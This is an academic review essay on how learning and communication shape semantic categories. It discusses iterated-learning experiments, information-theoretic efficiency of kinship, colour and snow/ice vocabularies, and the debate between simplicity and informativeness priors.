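The sum over $h$ gives the probability of hearing labels $y$ for these objects, and the sum over $y$ removes the labels. The starting point is only approximate because a teacher has learned from a different sample of objects than her pupil, and her probabilities needn't match those the pupil's sample would give.

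To get round this, Perfors and Navarro assume that samples are representative, meaning that any sample leads to roughly the same beliefs as the average sample. They call this a relatively weak assumption, and it seems reasonable if each learner sees plenty of objects. But a learner who sees only three squares may happen to see three dark ones, so the approximation is least reliable when the bottleneck is narrow. With no objects, the formula returns the prior.

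A defender of the original theorem could reply that beliefs formed by looking at objects are part of the prior. Perfors and Navarro answer that the proof requires every learner to have the same prior, which would be true only if they had all seen exactly the same objects. Representative samples make the priors nearly the same, so the two results are closer than they appear. They still differ in what happens when the world changes, because clusters of objects can affect the speed of a chain but not where it ends for Griffiths and Kalish's samplers, while they affect both for Perfors and Navarro's learners.

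When learners choose the most likely language in Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, the prior determines which language is preferred, but the world can change how far it dominates. The quantity $s$ in their formula is the share of encountered objects on which the languages agree, and the preferred language becomes more dominant as those objects become more common. Perfors and Navarro also say that the structure of the world plays no part for such learners, which is too strong for this example.

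We don't know whether language learners have the expectations that Perfors and Navarro describe. Perfors and Navarro find the idea most plausible for words, because children see many objects before learning their names. It's less clear that looking at the world would give a child expectations about grammar.

### Squares with gaps between them

Perfors and Navarro's experiment used 36 squares in six sizes and six shades. For the control chains, both the sizes and the shades were evenly spaced. In the size condition, the squares measured 10, 15, 20, 50, 55 or 60 units across. In the colour condition, the sizes were evenly spaced but the brightness levels were 0, 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100 per cent. The rest of the procedure followed the 2008 study, except that it had no filter.

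Perfors and Navarro ran two chains of 20 people in each condition. They compared the final words with two ideal systems, one separating small squares from large ones and the other separating dark squares from light ones. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| Condition | Match to small/large | Match to dark/light |
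|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gap in size | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Gap in shade | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The words divided the squares at the gap, and without a gap they matched neither system. But each condition had only two chains, so an average can hide a large difference between them. One colour chain ended with the 18 darkest squares under one word and the 18 lightest under another, which is a perfect match. The average was 0.70, so the other chain must have scored only about 0.39. Perfors and Navarro call the results somewhat preliminary, though they note that other studies of iterated learning have used similar numbers of chains.

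The experiment supports the claim that the world matters more strongly than it supports Perfors and Navarro's explanation of why. A participant with no expectations about which squares exist might simply prefer to give similar squares the same name. Moving the sizes apart would make her more likely to divide the squares by size, too. In Griffiths and Kalish's terms, the new squares would have changed her prior over ways of dividing them. Keeping the same squares and changing how often people see each one would help separate the explanations, and Perfors and Navarro list varying frequency among the tests still to be done. They also suggest starting chains with the wrong system, such as a division by size for squares with a gap in shade.

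*Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2014), the journal version, keeps the mathematical argument and supports it with a series of experiments. The conference title said that language evolution "is" shaped by the world. The change to "can be" suits the result, which depends on what learners expect.

Perfors and Navarro think their account may also explain why the set of things to be named affected the outcome in earlier simulations. *The Evolution of Meaning-space Structure through Iterated Learning* (Kirby, 2007) compared two languages for 100 objects when each learner saw 50 examples. One language built its words from eight features, each with two values, and its speakers could still name every object after eight generations. The other had a separate word for each object, and its speakers could name 45 per cent of them after one generation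 and none after eight. Earlier work had found that building words from parts was a greater advantage when objects had more features.

These simulations show that the things being named can matter, but they don't test Perfors and Navarro's explanation. Kirby's simulated speakers couldn't invent words, so when learners failed to hear a word, the chain lost it permanently. A chain with no words could never recover, which breaks the explanation's condition that every language must be reachable from every other.

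### When learners can check for themselves

In all these chains, learners may look at objects, but they can learn the labels only from other people. Someone learning about edible plants or the weather can also gather evidence directly. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) modelled this situation in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*. Each learner inherits a belief from the previous generation, updates it after observing the world and passes it on.

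The learners had to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, which were really 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each learner saw one outcome. With perfect communication, the chain would do as well as one person who had seen all the outcomes, because each learner would inherit everything her predecessors knew. The researchers limited communication to a certain number of bits and calculated the best way to compress beliefs within that limit. This bottleneck restricts how precisely a learner can pass on a belief, not how many labelled examples she provides.

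With less than about seven bits of communication, later generations did worse than the first and never caught up. With no communication, the compression method gave every learner much the same belief, as if she had already seen each outcome three times. That belief was wrong, and a single new observation couldn't correct it. A learner who started without any such belief would have done better. By generation 20, chains with two or three bits did even worse than chains with none.

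Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, performance often fell for a few generations, recovered and then levelled off. Some beliefs passed through the channel accurately but others almost never did, so a learner might reach a better estimate and be unable to pass it on. Above 10 bits, knowledge accumulated steadily, and the results were almost as good as with perfect communication. The thresholds depend on the task, and somewhat fewer bits could be enough if learners chose successful teachers.

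Prystawski and colleagues also proved a limit for a simpler task, in which the chain must identify the correct hypothesis from $N$ equally likely ones. Let $C$ be the total number of bits that pass from learner to learner, and let $L$ be the number of bits about the right answer in the first learner's initial belief and in everyone's new observations. The chance of a wrong final answer is at least

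$$1 - \frac{\min(C, L) + 1}{\log_2 N}$$

With 1,024 hypotheses, $\log_2 N$ is 10. If learners pass on 20 bits in total but get only four bits of information about the answer, the chain will be wrong at least half the time. Better communication wouldn't lower that minimum error rate, because the learners haven't learned enough about the answer. The minimum is the same if they gather plenty of evidence but pass on only four bits.

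This model describes learning about something that has a right answer, which is only partly true of category systems. A child can discover for herself that some containers have wide necks and others narrow ones, but she can only learn from other people which ones Spanish speakers call *frasco*.

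## Why do the world's languages use so few of the possible category systems?

If children can learn names like *frasco* only from other people, a language could in principle group things in almost any way. Actual languages differ a great deal, but within limits. Imel and colleagues note that some languages lack separate words for blue, green and brown, but that every known language distinguishes black from white.

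Words for relatives show the same mixture of variety and limits. *Kinship and Human Thought* (Levinson, 2012) discusses Charles Kemp and Terry Regier's comparison of 487 languages. The 56 relatives in their study can be divided into named groups in about $10^{55}$ ways. Any 487 languages would use only a tiny fraction of these, so the small number is not surprising. But the real systems cluster among those that are both easy to define and useful in conversation, and this does need explaining.

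### Counting the rules for relatives

Kemp and Regier measured how complex a kinship system is by writing it as a set of rules that define its terms. They started from a few basic ideas, such as *parent*, *female* and *older*, and allowed each rule to combine at most two. A mother is a female parent, which takes one rule, and a grandmother is the mother of a parent, which takes one more. The English system needs 15 rules. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, needs 24 rules for its 18 terms, partly because a woman and her maternal grandmother use the same word for each other.

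To measure informativeness, they asked how much a listener still has to find out after hearing a word. If $p_i$ is the probability that a speaker needs to mention relative $i$, the missing information in bits is

$$c_i = -\log_2 \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \text{ in the same category}} p_j}$$

If an English speaker mentions both grandmothers equally often, saying "my grandmother" leaves out one bit of information, namely whether she is the speaker's mother's mother or father's mother. Averaging $c_i$ over everything people need to say gives the information missing under a whole system, so a vague word matters more if it covers relatives people often mention.

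Kemp and Regier couldn't check all $10^{55}$ systems, so they compared the real ones with a large sample of alternatives, and then with all 830 million systems that can be built from categories found in more than two of the languages. In both comparisons, most real systems were near the best possible trade-off, meaning that few alternatives were better on one measure without being worse on the other. Real systems also usually did better than altered versions of themselves, such as versions that swapped the terms for siblings with those for aunts and uncles.

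That last result depends on communicative need, which Kemp and Regier estimated from how often phrases like "my mother" occur in English and German texts. People mention siblings more than aunts, and grandparents more than grandchildren. Languages also tend to divide siblings more finely than aunts and uncles, and grandparents more finely than grandchildren. Some of this need probably comes from the world, since everyone has parents but not everyone has children. But texts in two European languages are weak evidence of what speakers of 487 languages talk about.

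### What a bit of complexity buys

Counting rules works for kinship terms, but it's hard to say what rules would define *green*. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, proposed a measure that needs no rules. In their model, a speaker looks at a colour. Because perception is imprecise, the meaning $m$ she forms is a set of probabilities over all the colours it might be. She then chooses a word $w$ with probability $q(w \mid m)$. The listener reconstructs a meaning by averaging all the meanings for which speakers use that word, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

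The complexity of the vocabulary is the information that words carry about the speaker's meanings:

$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\, q(w \mid m) \log_2 \frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is communicative need. Accuracy, $I(W;U)$, is the information that words carry about $U$, the thing the speaker has in mind. The best vocabulary has the lowest value of

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how many bits of complexity a bit of accuracy is worth. For each value of $\beta$, some vocabulary makes the best possible trade-off between the two. Plotted by complexity and accuracy, these vocabularies form a curve that shows the highest accuracy any language can reach at a given complexity.

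Suppose first that speakers need to mention four shades of grey, A, B, C and D, equally often, and that everyone can tell them apart perfectly. With one word for all four, complexity is zero and the listener has a one in four chance of guessing the right shade. Two words that cover two shades each have a complexity of one bit, and the chance rises to one in two. Four words have a complexity of two bits, and the listener is always right. Each bit of complexity therefore adds exactly one bit of accuracy. But it makes no difference which shades share a word. Grouping A with C and B with D is as good as grouping A with B and C with D.

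Now suppose A looks like B, and C looks like D. A speaker who sees A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is A and a 20 per cent chance that it is B, and the same goes for the other shades. If A and B share a word, a listener who hears it gives each of them a probability of one half. Her uncertainty falls from two bits to one, so accuracy is one bit. If A and C share a word, she gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. That leaves 1.72 bits of uncertainty, so accuracy is 0.28 bits.

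| Words | Groups | Complexity | Accuracy, distinct shades | Accuracy, similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | AB, CD | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | AC, BD | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.28 bits |

When the shades come in similar pairs, the first bit of complexity adds a full bit of accuracy if it separates the pairs, but the second adds only 0.28 bits. If each shade has one fixed name, the best number of words is one when $\beta$ is below 1, two when it is between 1 and about 3.6, and four above that. If speakers can use different words for the same shade, the finer distinctions become worthwhile at a slightly lower $\beta$.

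The preference for tidy categories therefore comes entirely from the similarities between the shades. Le, Lindeman and Alhama, in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, in effect work out the first case, with perfectly distinct things, for relatives. They argue that nobody confuses an aunt with a grandfather in the way people confuse two greens, so they leave out the blurred meanings. If $C$ is complexity and $H(U)$ is the uncertainty about which relative a speaker will mention, they prove that the information lost in conversation is

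$$L = H(U) - C + \text{the listener's error}$$

The last term measures how far the listener's guesses depart from the best possible guesses, given how speakers use each word. For an ideal listener it is zero, so $L = H(U) - C$ for any vocabulary, and even a language with one word for both mothers and great-nephews would lie on the curve. This is why English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese all lay exactly on the curve when Le and colleagues assumed an ideal listener. The four languages moved away from it when simulated listeners made random errors.

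The efficiency of kinship terms depends on how one measures complexity. Kemp and Regier's rules penalise a single word covering both mothers and great-nephews because its definition is long, but a count of bits does not. Le and colleagues' main advance is measuring need separately for each language. By their estimate, Vietnamese loses more information than the three European languages, although it distinguishes maternal from paternal grandparents and older from younger siblings. Loss depends on which relatives people mention as well as how many distinctions they can make.

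### Colour words near the limit

For colour, the similarities come from CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. Zaslavsky and colleagues represented each of the 330 chips in the World Color Survey as a blurred ball in this space. They took the speaker's choice of words from the recorded answers, and calculated how far each language lay from the curve:

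$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(F_\beta[\text{language}] - F_\beta[\text{best possible}]\right)$$

using the value of $\beta$ that suited the language best.

The survey's 110 languages and American English all lay close to the limit. To test the model on languages it had not seen, Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated communicative need from four fifths of the languages and scored the remaining fifth. The average deviation from the limit was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an older model that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms. The best theoretical vocabularies were also more like the real ones, with an average difference of 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the older model, on a scale where zero means identical.

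The differences between languages also follow a pattern. As $\beta$ rises, new categories appear in the theoretical vocabularies at particular values, much as a substance changes phase when it cools. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), by the same four researchers, concludes that small changes in $\beta$ account for much of the variation between languages. On this view, small and large colour vocabularies reflect the same trade-off, with slightly different weight on accuracy. The colour vocabularies in the survey are all fairly simple, with complexities between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, according to Carlsson and colleagues. By comparison, six equally common words, used consistently, would have a complexity of 2.58 bits, and a separate word for each chip would have a complexity of 8.4 bits if speakers needed to name all the chips equally often.

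Dividing colours into neat blocks is not enough to make a naming system as efficient as those of real languages. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, tested this using convexity, a common way of defining neatness. A category is convex if it contains everything that lies between any two of its members. They generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems, deliberately searching for inaccurate ones, and found many that were far less efficient than any real language. They also shifted each real system around the hue circle in 39 steps, which keeps the layout of its categories but moves them to other colours. The real system was more efficient than all 39 shifted versions in 93 per cent of languages, but more convex than all of them in only 13 per cent.

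Efficient categories needn't be convex, either. Imel and Zaslavsky give the example of telling a friend to go straight, meaning forwards or backwards, or to turn, meaning left or right. Each word covers two opposite directions, but the pair is efficient if the difference between going straight and turning is what matters. Northern Paiute's shared words for grandparents and grandchildren may be a real example.

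The 93 per cent figure overstates how well the theory picks out real languages. Carlsson and colleagues built 800 artificial systems by choosing chips at random as the centres of fuzzy categories, keeping only systems as complex as those in the survey. These tended to be more efficient than the real languages, and 38 per cent of them didn't closely resemble any language in the survey. Both results can hold because shifting is only one way to change a real system, and it usually makes the system less efficient. Together, they mean that efficiency rules out most possible vocabularies but doesn't narrow the rest down to human ones.

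### Ice, snow and the weather

If need matters, people who live in different places should divide up the same things differently. The best-known example, the number of Eskimo words for snow, has been exaggerated. Regier, Carstensen and Kemp (2016), in *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment*, tested a more modest claim by looking at which languages use one word for both snow and ice. Tohono O'odham, a language of southern Arizona, uses *gew* for both.

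They used a survey of reference works, chosen to cover many language families, and a larger set of online dictionaries. They left out languages with no word for ice or no word for snow because these tend to be spoken in warm places. They then estimated how likely a language is to use one word for both ice and snow at 8.7°C, the mean temperature they associated with English, and at 21.8°C, the mean for Nahuatl in Mexico.

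| Data | Languages with one word | Languages with separate words | Chance of one word at 8.7°C | Chance at 21.8°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference works | 13 | 37 | 9% | 31% |
| Online dictionaries | 21 | 145 | 3% | 26% |

These estimates account for the possibility that related languages inherited the same pattern. Even in the warmer climate, most languages use two separate words, so a warm climate permits the broad category but doesn't require it.

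Regier and colleagues checked whether languages in warm regions just have broader words in general. They looked at 935 pairs of meanings that share a word in at least ten languages, and only two pairs had a more significant link with warmth than ice and snow did. On Twitter, speakers of 18 languages mentioned ice and snow more in colder places, as did English speakers across 25 American urban areas, so people surrounded by snow don't seem to stop mentioning it because it is familiar. These data are correlations, but they support each step from climate to need and from need to words.

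Regier and colleagues reason that an extra word takes effort to store and process, and is worth that effort only if people use it often. This is closer to Kemp and Regier's way of counting complexity than to the formula for $F_\beta$, where complexity is an average over everything people say. If people mention ice and snow twice as often, but in the same proportion to each other, separating the two adds twice as many bits of complexity and twice as much accuracy, so the choice between one word and two stays the same. Need still matters in the formula because it affects which meanings dominate a category, but the fact that people in cold places talk more about ice and snow would not by itself explain why they have two words.

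### How did languages get there?

Levinson mainly objects that Kemp and Regier's model doesn't explain where categories come from. Such models, he writes, "merely place constraints on what is good to think and good to communicate". A language could have an efficient system because children simplify what they hear, because speakers repair misunderstandings, or because it inherited the system from its ancestor.

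Levinson takes the last possibility seriously. Kemp and Regier's sample left out closely related languages with similar kinship systems, but many of the remaining languages may still be distantly related. If some changes are also hard to reverse, languages could have similar systems because they started with similar ones. The 487 languages would then be much weaker evidence than 487 independent inventions. Social organisation also matters. In Crow systems, which go with clans that trace descent through mothers, the word for "father" may extend to a father's sister's son. Omaha systems, which go with clans that trace descent through fathers, are the mirror image. A general trade-off between simplicity and informativeness doesn't predict which of the two a society will have.

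Watching a language change is one way to tell whether its categories are under continuing pressure or simply inherited. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2021) follows Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, over about four decades. Its colour naming changed but stayed close to the limit of efficiency. In simulations, random drift that preserved structured colour categories but had no pressure for efficiency was unlikely to give the same result. This is better evidence of a pressure than any comparison of present-day languages, though it comes from a single language and doesn't identify what produced the pressure.

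History may matter even if languages are under pressure to be efficient. *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) argues that a language's existing colour vocabulary limits how it can change next, for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Two languages with the same needs could then settle on different efficient systems because they began with different words. Levinson suggested combining studies of descent with experiments on iterated learning, and later researchers have used such experiments to look for the mechanism.

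### What the model takes for granted

Finding that a language's categories are efficient also doesn't show whether their structure came from the world or from people, because researchers supply much of that structure before they score any language. In the colour model, they supply it through the set of things to be named, the perceptual space and communicative need.

CIELAB describes how light looks to human eyes, so it already combines facts about light with facts about people. A close fit shows that colour words suit human vision, but not whether the boundaries would fall in the same places for a creature that saw the same surfaces differently. Kemp and Regier's basic ideas for describing relatives also combine the two kinds of fact. *Parent* refers to a biological fact, but counting *female* as simple and "born on a Tuesday" as complicated reflects how people think. The 330 chips are also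 a choice, because they form a regular grid made for research rather than a sample of the colours people see in daily life.

Need is even harder to measure, because nobody has recorded how often speakers of the 110 languages mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred it from the naming data, using a statistical method that assumes as little as possible, and averaged the result over languages. Testing on left-out languages guards against fitting the peculiarities of one language, but not against fitting tendencies that all the languages share, which are what the theory is supposed to explain. If people everywhere name some colours distinctively for a reason other than need, the method may still count this as need. This may also affect the shifted systems in Imel and Zaslavsky's test, since the need distribution was estimated from the unshifted ones.

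Perception can produce patterns that look like effects of communicative need. People tend to communicate more precisely about warm colours than cool ones, perhaps because they have more reason to talk about warm colours. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that the shape of perceptual space could produce this advantage by itself, although need still explains something more. To separate need from perception, researchers would have to measure need from what people say or do, without looking at how they divide up the colours. The Twitter counts for ice and snow come closer to this, because they record how often people mention ice and snow, while the dictionaries record separately whether the two share a word.

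## Does learning make categories simple, informative or both?

Levinson objected that a language can have an efficient vocabulary without anyone knowing how it got one. In 2015, Alexandra Carstensen, Terry Regier and two colleagues proposed that teaching might be enough to make a vocabulary efficient, even if nobody uses the words in conversation. *Précis of Universals and variation in language and thought* (Carstensen, 2019) describes the two studies behind this proposal. One reanalysed Xu and colleagues' colour chains, which had drifted towards the colour systems of real languages, and found that the systems had also become more informative. In the other, new chains of people learned and passed on invented words for spatial relations, and these systems became more informative too. *Language evolution in the lab tends toward informative communication* (Guha, Carstensen and Regier, 2014)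 had reported an early version of the work, in which systems came to resemble real languages as they became more informative.

Carstensen concluded that people favour efficient systems when they learn. It's not obvious why they would if they never have to make themselves understood. She suggests that remembering is like sending a message to oneself, so a category that is too broad loses information even when there is no one else to communicate with.

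To test this, she looked at how speakers of English, Dutch, Chichewa and Máíhɨki sorted pictures of spatial relations into piles. The four languages differ greatly in how finely they divide these relations, but their speakers divided the pictures about equally finely. The Chichewa and Máíhɨki speakers' piles were also closer to an efficient grouping than to the words of their own languages. This suggests that people balance detail against economy even when they aren't talking, although people asked to sort pictures will probably avoid putting them all in one pile anyway.

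The proposal was hard to reconcile with earlier chains, such as those of 2008, in which learning alone had reduced 27 words to a handful. Carr and colleagues therefore built a model in which a preference for simple systems would produce visibly different categories from a preference for informative ones.

### Two kinds of learner

The learners in this model have to name 64 things arranged in an 8 × 8 grid, using up to four labels. They all apply Bayes' rule and sample a system from the posterior, so they differ only in their priors. One kind of learner prefers systems with short descriptions:

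$$P(L) \propto 2^{-\text{complexity}(L)}$$

Each extra bit of description halves the prior probability of system $L$. A description lists the rectangles that make up each category, so a rectangular block needs one rectangle and a scattered category needs many.

The other kind of learner prefers systems with a low communicative cost:

$$P(L) \propto 2^{-\text{cost}(L)}, \qquad \text{cost}(L) = -\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m \mid C)$$

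Here $P(m)$ is how often speakers need to mention thing $m$, which the model takes to be the same for everything. $P(m \mid C)$ is the chance that a listener who hears the label for $m$'s category, $C$, will think of $m$:

$$P(m \mid C) \propto \sum_{m' \in C} e^{-d(m,\,m')^2}$$

Listeners tend to think of things near the middle of a category, as measured by distance on the grid. Communication works better when there are more categories or when the categories are more compact. These learners prefer systems that would work well for communication, even though they never talk to anyone.

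The next table shows both measures for some tidy systems. The description lengths are calculated with all sizes of rectangle equally likely, and all positions equally likely for a given size. The costs are calculated for a listener who sometimes guesses a thing just outside the category.

| System | Description length | Communicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 5 bits | 6.0 bits |
| Two halves | 17 bits | 5.1 bits |
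| Three stripes | 26 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Four stripes | 36 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Four quadrants | 39 bits | 4.2 bits |

Scattering four labels over the grid at random loses about 5 bits in communication and takes several hundred bits to describe, so both kinds of learner prefer four stripes or four quadrants. But the simplicity prior makes four stripes about ten times as likely as four quadrants, and three stripes nearly 700 times as likely as four. It therefore predicts that people will divide the grid along one dimension and gradually lose categories. The informativeness prior predicts that they will keep all four categories and arrange them as quadrants, because the members of a square block are closer together than those of a long stripe.

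The informativeness prior is very weak, however, making quadrants only about 7 per cent more likely than stripes. In simulations, learners with this prior kept all four labels but left them scattered. Carr and colleagues had to raise the prior to the power of 500 before chains moved towards quadrants. The prior is weak partly because the cost is an average per thing, while the description length is a total for the whole system.

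In chains with the simplicity prior, communicative cost first fell because the categories became compact, then rose as labels disappeared. If an experimenter stopped such a chain early, the learners would seem to prefer informative systems.

### Circles of different sizes

Carr and colleagues then ran the same procedure with 224 people. The 64 things were circles in eight sizes, each containing a line at one of eight angles. Participants saw 32 of the circles, four times each, with one of four invented words such as *zix* or *pov*. They then chose a word for each of the 64 circles, earning two cents for every correct answer, and their choices became the next person's language. All 12 chains started from random labels. Each ran for at least ten generations, and then until two people in a row gave identical answers.

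Two chains ended with one word for everything, one with two words, eight with three, and only one with all four. The ten chains that still made distinctions all divided the grid into stripes rather than quadrants, eight by angle and two by size. Over the first ten generations, the systems' descriptions became about 23 bits shorter per generation, and people copied them more accurately. Communicative cost did not change significantly.

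That flat average probably hides opposite trends. By the scores in the table, a chain that goes from random labels to three stripes improves from about 5 bits to 4.6, while one that ends with a single word worsens to 6. Carr and colleagues likewise argue that more compact categories made the systems more informative, but that the loss of categories cancelled out this gain.

They also fitted each prior to people's answers, letting both its strength and the rate of random errors vary. The simplicity prior fitted far better, with only slight strengthening, to a power of 1.37, and an error rate of 23 per cent. The best fit for the informativeness prior raised it to a power of 243, with an error rate of 37 per cent. These figures exclude a quarter of the participants, whose answers had little to do with what they had been taught.

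Because the researchers fitted each prior separately, the comparison doesn't rule out that learners might prefer both simplicity and informativeness. Carr and colleagues accept this possibility, but they argue that a preference for simplicity already explains a great deal about learning in general, so anyone who proposes a second preference should find something that simplicity can't explain.

### Could simplicity explain the earlier result?

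On this view, the chains that Carstensen and her colleagues studied became more informative only because they couldn't easily lose categories. The colour chains had a fixed number of terms. In the spatial chains, learners saw every picture, so there was no transmission bottleneck in the usual sense and categories would disappear only slowly. The systems could still become simpler if people gave similar things the same name, which also lowers communicative cost.

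To check this, Carr and colleagues simulated learners who had the simplicity prior and saw every item twice. Communicative cost fell from 5 bits to about 4.7 in ten generations, similar to the fall from about 5.8 to 5.5 bits in the spatial chains. Over 100 generations, the loss of categories gradually cancelled this reduction.

One difficulty is that people can easily consider the size of a circle separately from the angle of its line, but they see a colour's hue and lightness together. *Induction and interaction in the evolution of language and conceptual structure* (Carr, 2019) discusses earlier chains in which categories based on one feature were easier to learn than those based on two, especially when people could separate the features. Stripes may therefore be simple for circles but not for colours.

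Carr and colleagues chose circles because an experiment with colours couldn't have distinguished a preference for simplicity from a preference for informativeness. The simplest way to describe colour categories might be to list a typical example of each and assign every other colour to the nearest one. That would produce the rounded categories that a preference for informativeness also predicts. The experiment therefore shows a preference for simplicity only in how people categorise circles. For colours and spatial relations, it shows only that simplicity could explain the results.

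### A second look at the same chains

In 2025, Imel and colleagues scored the circle chains and the colour chains with the Information Bottleneck, which measures how well a vocabulary trades complexity for accuracy. Two of the four researchers, Jennifer Culbertson and Simon Kirby, had also worked on the 2020 study. In both sets of chains, the vocabularies moved towards the theoretical limit of this trade-off and became more like the best possible vocabularies.

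Imel and colleagues also compared the final system of each chain with 1,000 versions of it with shuffled labels. In each study, all but two of the final systems were more efficient than all of their shuffled versions. For the circles, the two exceptions must come from the chains that ended with a single word, because shuffling a single label leaves the system unchanged.

Most chains stopped somewhere between a single word and the most informative system possible with their number of words. Imel and colleagues inferred that people were balancing complexity against accuracy rather than only minimising complexity. This surprised them because the participants never communicated. They suggest that people might mildly prefer informative words even when they don't need them, or that the result might come from the design of the experiments.

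There is a good case for the second possibility. The instructions prevented the colour chains from ending with a single word. The circle chains stopped once two people in a row agreed. Carr and colleagues expected longer chains to become simpler still, although three chains that had settled early mostly kept their categories afterwards. The comparison with shuffled systems is also easy to pass, because shuffling breaks up compact categories, so a compact system will nearly always do better, whatever made it compact. The movement towards the limit is ambiguous too, because a language with one word for everything has zero complexity and zero accuracy, which puts it exactly on the limit.

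### What counts as simple

The two papers can interpret the same chains differently partly because they define simplicity differently. Suppose four words each name 16 circles, and each circle always gets the same name. The system's Information Bottleneck complexity is then 2 bits whether the categories are scattered, striped or square, because it depends only on how often each word is used. By Carr and colleagues' measure, the scattered version is far more complex than the striped one.

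| Change in the system | Description length | Communicative cost | Information Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered categories become compact | Shorter | Lower | Same complexity, more accurate |
| Two categories merge | Usually shorter | Higher | Less complex, usually less accurate |
| Four quadrants become four stripes | Slightly shorter | Slightly higher | Same complexity, accuracy depends on how people see the circles |

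When learners group similar circles under one word, they make the system simpler by one measure and more accurate by another. So the claim that they prefer simplicity and the claim that they move towards efficient compression can describe the same behaviour. In *Induction and interaction*, Carr points out that compactness avoids the usual trade-off because it helps both learners and users of a system. The loss of categories is better evidence because it makes a system easier to learn but less useful. People did lose categories in the circle chains.

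The papers also disagree about which circles look alike. Carr and colleagues treated one step in size as equal to one step in angle, citing an earlier study in which people's judgements closely matched distances on the grid. Imel and colleagues cite work from 1964 by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued that people tend to attend to one feature at a time. They therefore defined the distance between two circles as

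$$d_\alpha = \alpha\,(\text{difference in angle})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\text{difference in size})^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight people give to angle. If $\alpha$ were 1, circles that differed only in size would look identical. Words for different sizes would then tell a listener nothing, and stripes by angle would be an excellent system. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, neither feature would have an advantage.

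Nobody had measured $\alpha$, so Imel and colleagues tried 11 values and noted which made each chain most efficient. The best value was 0.7 for six of the 12 chains, and the researchers then used it for all 12. It suited the chains that had divided the circles by angle, but the two that had divided them by size did best at 0.3 or 0.4 and stayed short of the limit at 0.7.

Imel and colleagues argue that this choice couldn't have created a trend, because the weight is the same in every generation. That argument is weaker than it seems, because random labels favour neither feature, while most chains ended with stripes by angle. A weight that favours angle therefore improves the scores of later generations more than those of earlier ones.

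The choice can't explain why the colour chains also moved towards the limit, since their distances came from the standard CIELAB space. Independent similarity ratings would show how much of the trend for the circles is real, and Imel and colleagues plan to use them in future work.

### What conversation adds

Kirby and colleagues argued in 2015 that learning pushes languages to be compressible, while conversation pushes them to be expressive. In the triangle experiments by Carr and colleagues, communicating pairs generally kept more words than single learners, which fits this argument.

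Pairs of people who communicate are rather bad at creating good categories by themselves, as Silvey, Kirby and Smith reported in *Communication Leads to the Emergence of Sub-optimal Category Structures*. In 2019, the same researchers compared people who sorted things alone, pairs who communicated, chains of single learners and chains of communicating pairs. They concluded, as Carr and colleagues report, that communication is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for compact categories. Repeated learning produced compact categories, which then worked well in communication as a side effect.

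Carr's thesis describes one experiment with chains of pairs. The stimuli were 25 shapes, made by gradually morphing four random polygons into one another, so there were no obvious boundaries between them. Each pair could use up to 30 words. Over five generations, the pairs made fewer distinctions, and the categories became easier to learn and more convex.

A likely reason conversation alone does badly is that two partners only have to agree with each other, so an odd set of names can work well for them if they never have to teach it to a newcomer.

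Carlsson and colleagues separated the two influences more cleanly by using neural networks. In each generation, a speaker network learned colour words from the previous speaker's 300 examples. It then played a game with a listener network, which heard a word and had to pick the colour the speaker had seen. The two networks shared a reward of

$$e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance in CIELAB between the speaker's colour and the listener's choice. A choice 10 units away earned 0.90, and one 50 units away earned 0.08. After both networks had adjusted to earn more, the speaker produced examples for the next generation.

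With transmission but no game, the final vocabularies were efficient but often simpler than those of real languages, and about 6 per cent had only one word. With the game but no new generations, they were more informative, and many were more complex than any language in the World Color Survey. With both transmission and the game, they stayed within the range of real languages, even when the networks had 100 words available. These results give each side of the dispute some support. Learning alone produced efficient systems, as Carstensen had argued, but often made them too simple, as Carr and colleagues would expect.

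The combination also favoured human-like systems over other efficient ones. Carlsson and colleagues started 302 runs from artificial vocabularies that were efficient but unlike any in the survey. The average difference from the nearest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, where zero means identical, and efficiency improved slightly. For three colour terms, the theoretically best system doesn't resemble real languages, but most runs ended with a system close to real ones.

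Being easy to learn was not enough to make a vocabulary especially efficient. The researchers also made vocabularies that divided colours by hue and ignored lightness. A network could learn these from examples at least as well as it learned real vocabularies, but they were not especially efficient.

The networks' success depends partly on the reward. Because a near miss earns almost as much as a correct answer, the game itself encourages speakers to group similar colours. A game that rewarded only exact answers might not encourage this. Carlsson and colleagues say they don't yet know which features of the process matter, and their networks had none of the context that helps people work out what a speaker means.

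### Agreement without generations

Conversation may shape categories more when many people take part. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) asked why separate societies arrive at similar categories even though individuals sort unfamiliar things so differently. They had people in online groups of different sizes name ambiguous shapes together, with no generations of teachers and learners. Small groups developed category systems that differed widely from one another, while large groups repeatedly arrived at similar ones.

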